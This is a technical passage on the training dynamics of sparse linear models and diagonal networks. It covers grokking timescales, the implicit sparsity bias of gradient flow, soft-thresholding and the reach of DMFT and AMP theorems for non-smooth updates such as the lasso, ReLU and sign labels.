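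When there are fewer examples than weights, the network first fits the training data with many small nonzero weights and generalises poorly. Around time $2\log(\alpha)/\lambda$, the corner becomes sharp enough that the network moves to a sparse solution. The duration of this move does not grow with $\alpha$. If the true weights are sparse, the test error drops. This is grokking, but the delay is the time weight decay takes to change the effective penalty, rather than the time the neuron takes to align with a hidden signal, as in phase retrieval.

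With a small $\alpha$, the corner is sharp from the start, but there is another kind of delay because every weight has to grow from near zero. This takes a time of about $2\log(1/\alpha)/\Delta$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.3$, a target of 1 takes about 13 units of time, a target of 0.5 takes 46 and a target of 0.31 takes 921. The network thus learns its weights one after another, largest first, and never learns those below the threshold.

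Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive these timescales with the same heuristic method that Montanari and Urbani used for two-layer networks. In their simulations with 200 weights, dividing time by $\log\alpha$ made the test-error curves for different large values of $\alpha$ line up. For small $\alpha$, the training-error curves lined up when time was divided by $\log(1/\alpha)$.

### Sparse solutions without a penalty

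The network can favour sparse solutions even with $\lambda=0$. When there are fewer examples than weights, many solutions fit the data perfectly. The equation for the weights becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sinh^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{w}{\alpha^2}\Big)=-g,$$

so $\sinh^{-1}(w/\alpha^2)$ accumulates the gradient. Gradient flow therefore ends at the perfect fit that minimises a penalty with this expression as its slope. Woodworth and colleagues proved this in 2020 for any data set. The DMFT derivation covers only random data and is heuristic, but it also predicts the test error.

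For large $\alpha$, the slope is proportional to $w$, as for a quadratic penalty. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the penalty slowly approaches a multiple of the absolute value, whose slope is the same for all positive weights. At $\alpha=0.1$, the slopes at $w=0.5$ and $w=1$ are 4.6 and 5.3, a difference of 15%. At $\alpha=0.01$, they are 9.2 and 9.9, which is still a difference of about 8%.

A sharper corner again makes training slower. The loss falls like $e^{-2\gamma t}$, and the rate $\gamma$ increases with $\alpha$. With half as many examples as weights, $\gamma$ is about $0.17\,\alpha^2$ for large $\alpha$, and it goes to zero as $\alpha$ does. For sparse targets, a small $\alpha$ gives a lower final test error, but training takes longer to reach it. Nishiyama and Imaizumi suggest that "better solutions are harder to find" may be a general principle for these networks.

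### Tests and the truncated proof

Nishiyama and Imaizumi checked the end points by simulating networks with 500 weights, where a tenth of the true weights were 1 and the rest were 0. The final training and test errors agreed with the equations, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the final weights also had the predicted distribution, including a spike at exactly zero. In tests without a penalty, the results agreed with the theory as well for suitably scaled inputs of $+1$ and $-1$ as for Gaussian inputs.

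They also took inputs from a gene-expression data set with 801 samples, removed the correlations between features, then drew 100 samples and 200 features at random. The final errors again matched the predictions, although these inputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Training converged at a different rate from the prediction, but was still slower for smaller $\alpha$. They attribute the difference to removing correlations with only 801 samples, which raises the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and speeds up training slightly. These runs had no penalty, so they test the preference for sparse solutions that comes from the starting point. The evidence for the lasso end point comes only from simulated data.

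A proof for this network is difficult because the update for $u$ contains the product of $u$ and $g$, which grows too fast to be Lipschitz, not because of the corner. Nishiyama and Imaizumi therefore prove that the DMFT equations are exact for a truncated network, over any fixed time and for independent inputs that need not be Gaussian. In the truncated network, $u^2$ and $v^2$ are unchanged up to a limit $M$ and then fall smoothly to zero, so the truncation has no effect if they stay below $M$.

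The published check of the theorem's conditions looks incomplete. The theorem requires a Lipschitz constant that holds for all values of $g$, but the slope of the update with respect to $u$ still grows with $g$ after truncation. Large values of $g$ are rare, so an extra cut-off on $g$ might repair the argument. Even then, the lasso end point would remain heuristic, because the theorem covers only a fixed time and the corner becomes sharp only as time goes to infinity.

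### Thresholding the weights directly

In practice, a more common way to solve the lasso is proximal gradient descent. Each step takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared error and then applies soft-thresholding:

$$w_{k+1}=\mathrm{ST}\big(w_k-\eta g_k;\;\eta\lambda\big).$$

Adding the sign of the weight to the gradient would be simpler but works less well. For a single weight with target 0.2, $\lambda=0.3$ and $\eta=0.1$, the lasso solution is zero. From 0.01, the simple rule moves the weight to −0.001 and then to 0.049, and it keeps jumping around zero. The proximal step first moves the weight to 0.029. Because this is within the threshold of 0.03, it then sets the weight to exactly zero, where it stays.

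Soft-thresholding is Lipschitz, because it never moves two inputs further apart. AMP requires Lipschitz functions, and its correction terms depend only on those functions' average slopes. Nishiyama and Imaizumi use a version of the AMP reduction in which the new weight can be a general function of the old weight and the gradient, which allows proximal steps. Discrete-time DMFT should then be exact for any fixed number of these steps, even if the step size is not small. Nishiyama and Imaizumi also use AMP with soft-thresholding to calculate the distribution of the lasso solution's weights, which matches the diagonal network's end state.

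The discrete-time theorem of Gerbelot and colleagues covers differentiable penalties. As stated, the theorem does not cover proximal steps, because it applies to updates that add the data gradient as a separate term, whereas a proximal step applies the threshold after adding the gradient.

Suppose there are half as many examples as weights, the labels have no noise, and a tenth of the true weights are 1 and the rest are 0. Training starts at zero with $\eta=1$ and $\lambda=0.6$. In the first step, before thresholding, a typical weight is its true value plus Gaussian noise of variance $0.1/0.5=0.2$. The threshold then zeroes about 82% of the weights whose true value is 0 and keeps about 81% of those whose true value is 1. The mean squared test error falls from 0.1 to about 0.057, whereas without the threshold it would rise to 0.2.

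About 24% of the weights are now nonzero, so the average response to a push in the first step is 0.24. The new error on a training example is therefore

$$r_1=u_1-\frac{0.24}{0.5}\,r_0\approx u_1-0.49\,r_0 .$$

Without the threshold, the memory coefficient would be 2. The corner causes no difficulty in this calculation, and thresholding makes the memory weaker.

Soft-thresholding can also describe how training changes predictions. For smooth convex losses, Celentano and colleagues show that if training converges exponentially, the final prediction $r$ on a training example solves $r+S\,\ell(r)=u$. Here $u$ is the prediction without training on that example, and $S$ is the total response of the weights divided by $\delta$. Their proof requires a loss with two continuous derivatives, so it does not cover the absolute-error loss. If the same equation holds for that loss, training moves each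 prediction towards its label by $S$, or exactly onto the label if the label is within $S$. The model would then fit some training examples exactly and miss the others.

### ReLU and sign labels

A ReLU neuron's update jumps when its input crosses zero, even though its output is continuous. This is because the gradient contains the slope of the activation, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. For a training example with label 1, an input of 0.001 gives an error of almost 1, all of which enters the update, while an input of −0.001 gives no update.

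The jump changes the equations noticeably. Suppose one ReLU neuron learns from labels produced by another, starting from unrelated weights, and both neurons' inputs have variance 1. Stein's lemma gives an initial drift of

$$\Gamma=\frac12-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.34 .$$

Averaging the slope while ignoring the jump would give 0.5, almost 50% more than the value with the jump included. Leaving out the points without a derivative causes no such error for soft-thresholding or the Huber loss. Numerical solutions for ReLU therefore need to include the jump explicitly or smooth it.

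A sign label such as $y=\mathrm{sign}(r^*+z)$, where $r^*$ is the true signal and $z$ is noise, makes the update jump as a function of $r^*$, which stays fixed throughout training. With logistic loss, the update is still a smooth function of the model's prediction. The derivative with respect to $r^*$ appears in the term that pulls the weights towards the true weights, and Stein's lemma again gives it a finite value. For a true signal of variance 1 and noise of variance 0.01, the initial pull is 0.40 times the true weight.

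The theorems still exclude labels that depend discontinuously on the true weights. Celentano and colleagues list logistic regression among their applications, but their result for labels that depend on true weights requires the update to be smooth in those weights too. Gerbelot and colleagues assume that the labels depend continuously on them. Even so, the equations matched SGD in Nishiyama and Imaizumi's logistic-regression test.

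### Cases without a continuous-time theorem

"Not covered" in the table means that the theorems of Celentano, Gerbelot, Nishiyama and their colleagues do not apply as stated.

| Case | Update | Fixed number of steps | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty $\sqrt{w^2+c^2}$, fixed $c$ | Smooth | Covered | Covered |
| Huber loss, linear model | Corners | Within AMP theory | Not covered |
| Lasso by soft-thresholding | Corners | Within AMP theory | Not covered |
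| Diagonal linear network | Smooth, but grows too fast | Truncated version | Truncated version |
| Logistic loss, sign labels | Jumps only in the true signal | Not covered | Not covered |
| ReLU | Jumps in the prediction | Not covered | Not covered |

For sign labels, the gap is probably technical. Replacing the sign with a steep ramp between −0.01 and 0.01 changes the labels of about 0.8% of the examples when the true signal has variance 1. The logistic gradient is bounded, so these few changes can shift the training path only slightly over a fixed time. One could try to prove the result for the ramp and then make the ramp steeper.

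For the lasso, the difficulty arises as the step size $\eta$ goes to zero. A proximal step sets a small weight $w$ to zero, so the change per unit of time is about $-w/\eta$. The slope of this rule grows in magnitude from 10 at $\eta=0.1$ to 1,000 at $\eta=0.001$, but the existing proofs need a bound on the slope that does not depend on $\eta$. However, the steep slope also pulls weights together, which should make small errors shrink. A proof that uses this property might not need the bound.

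ReLU's derivative jumps at zero, so two nearly identical networks can fall on opposite sides of the jump and receive very different updates. The examples near the jump also change as the weights move. Rounding the corner over a fixed interval satisfies the smoothness conditions if the labels are bounded, but the resulting error bounds get worse as the interval shrinks. The differences in updates seem to average out often, since simulations of wide ReLU networks matched the infinite-width equations. But they apparently don't always average out at the next order of accuracy, because Panahi's finite-size formula fails for the exact ReLU.
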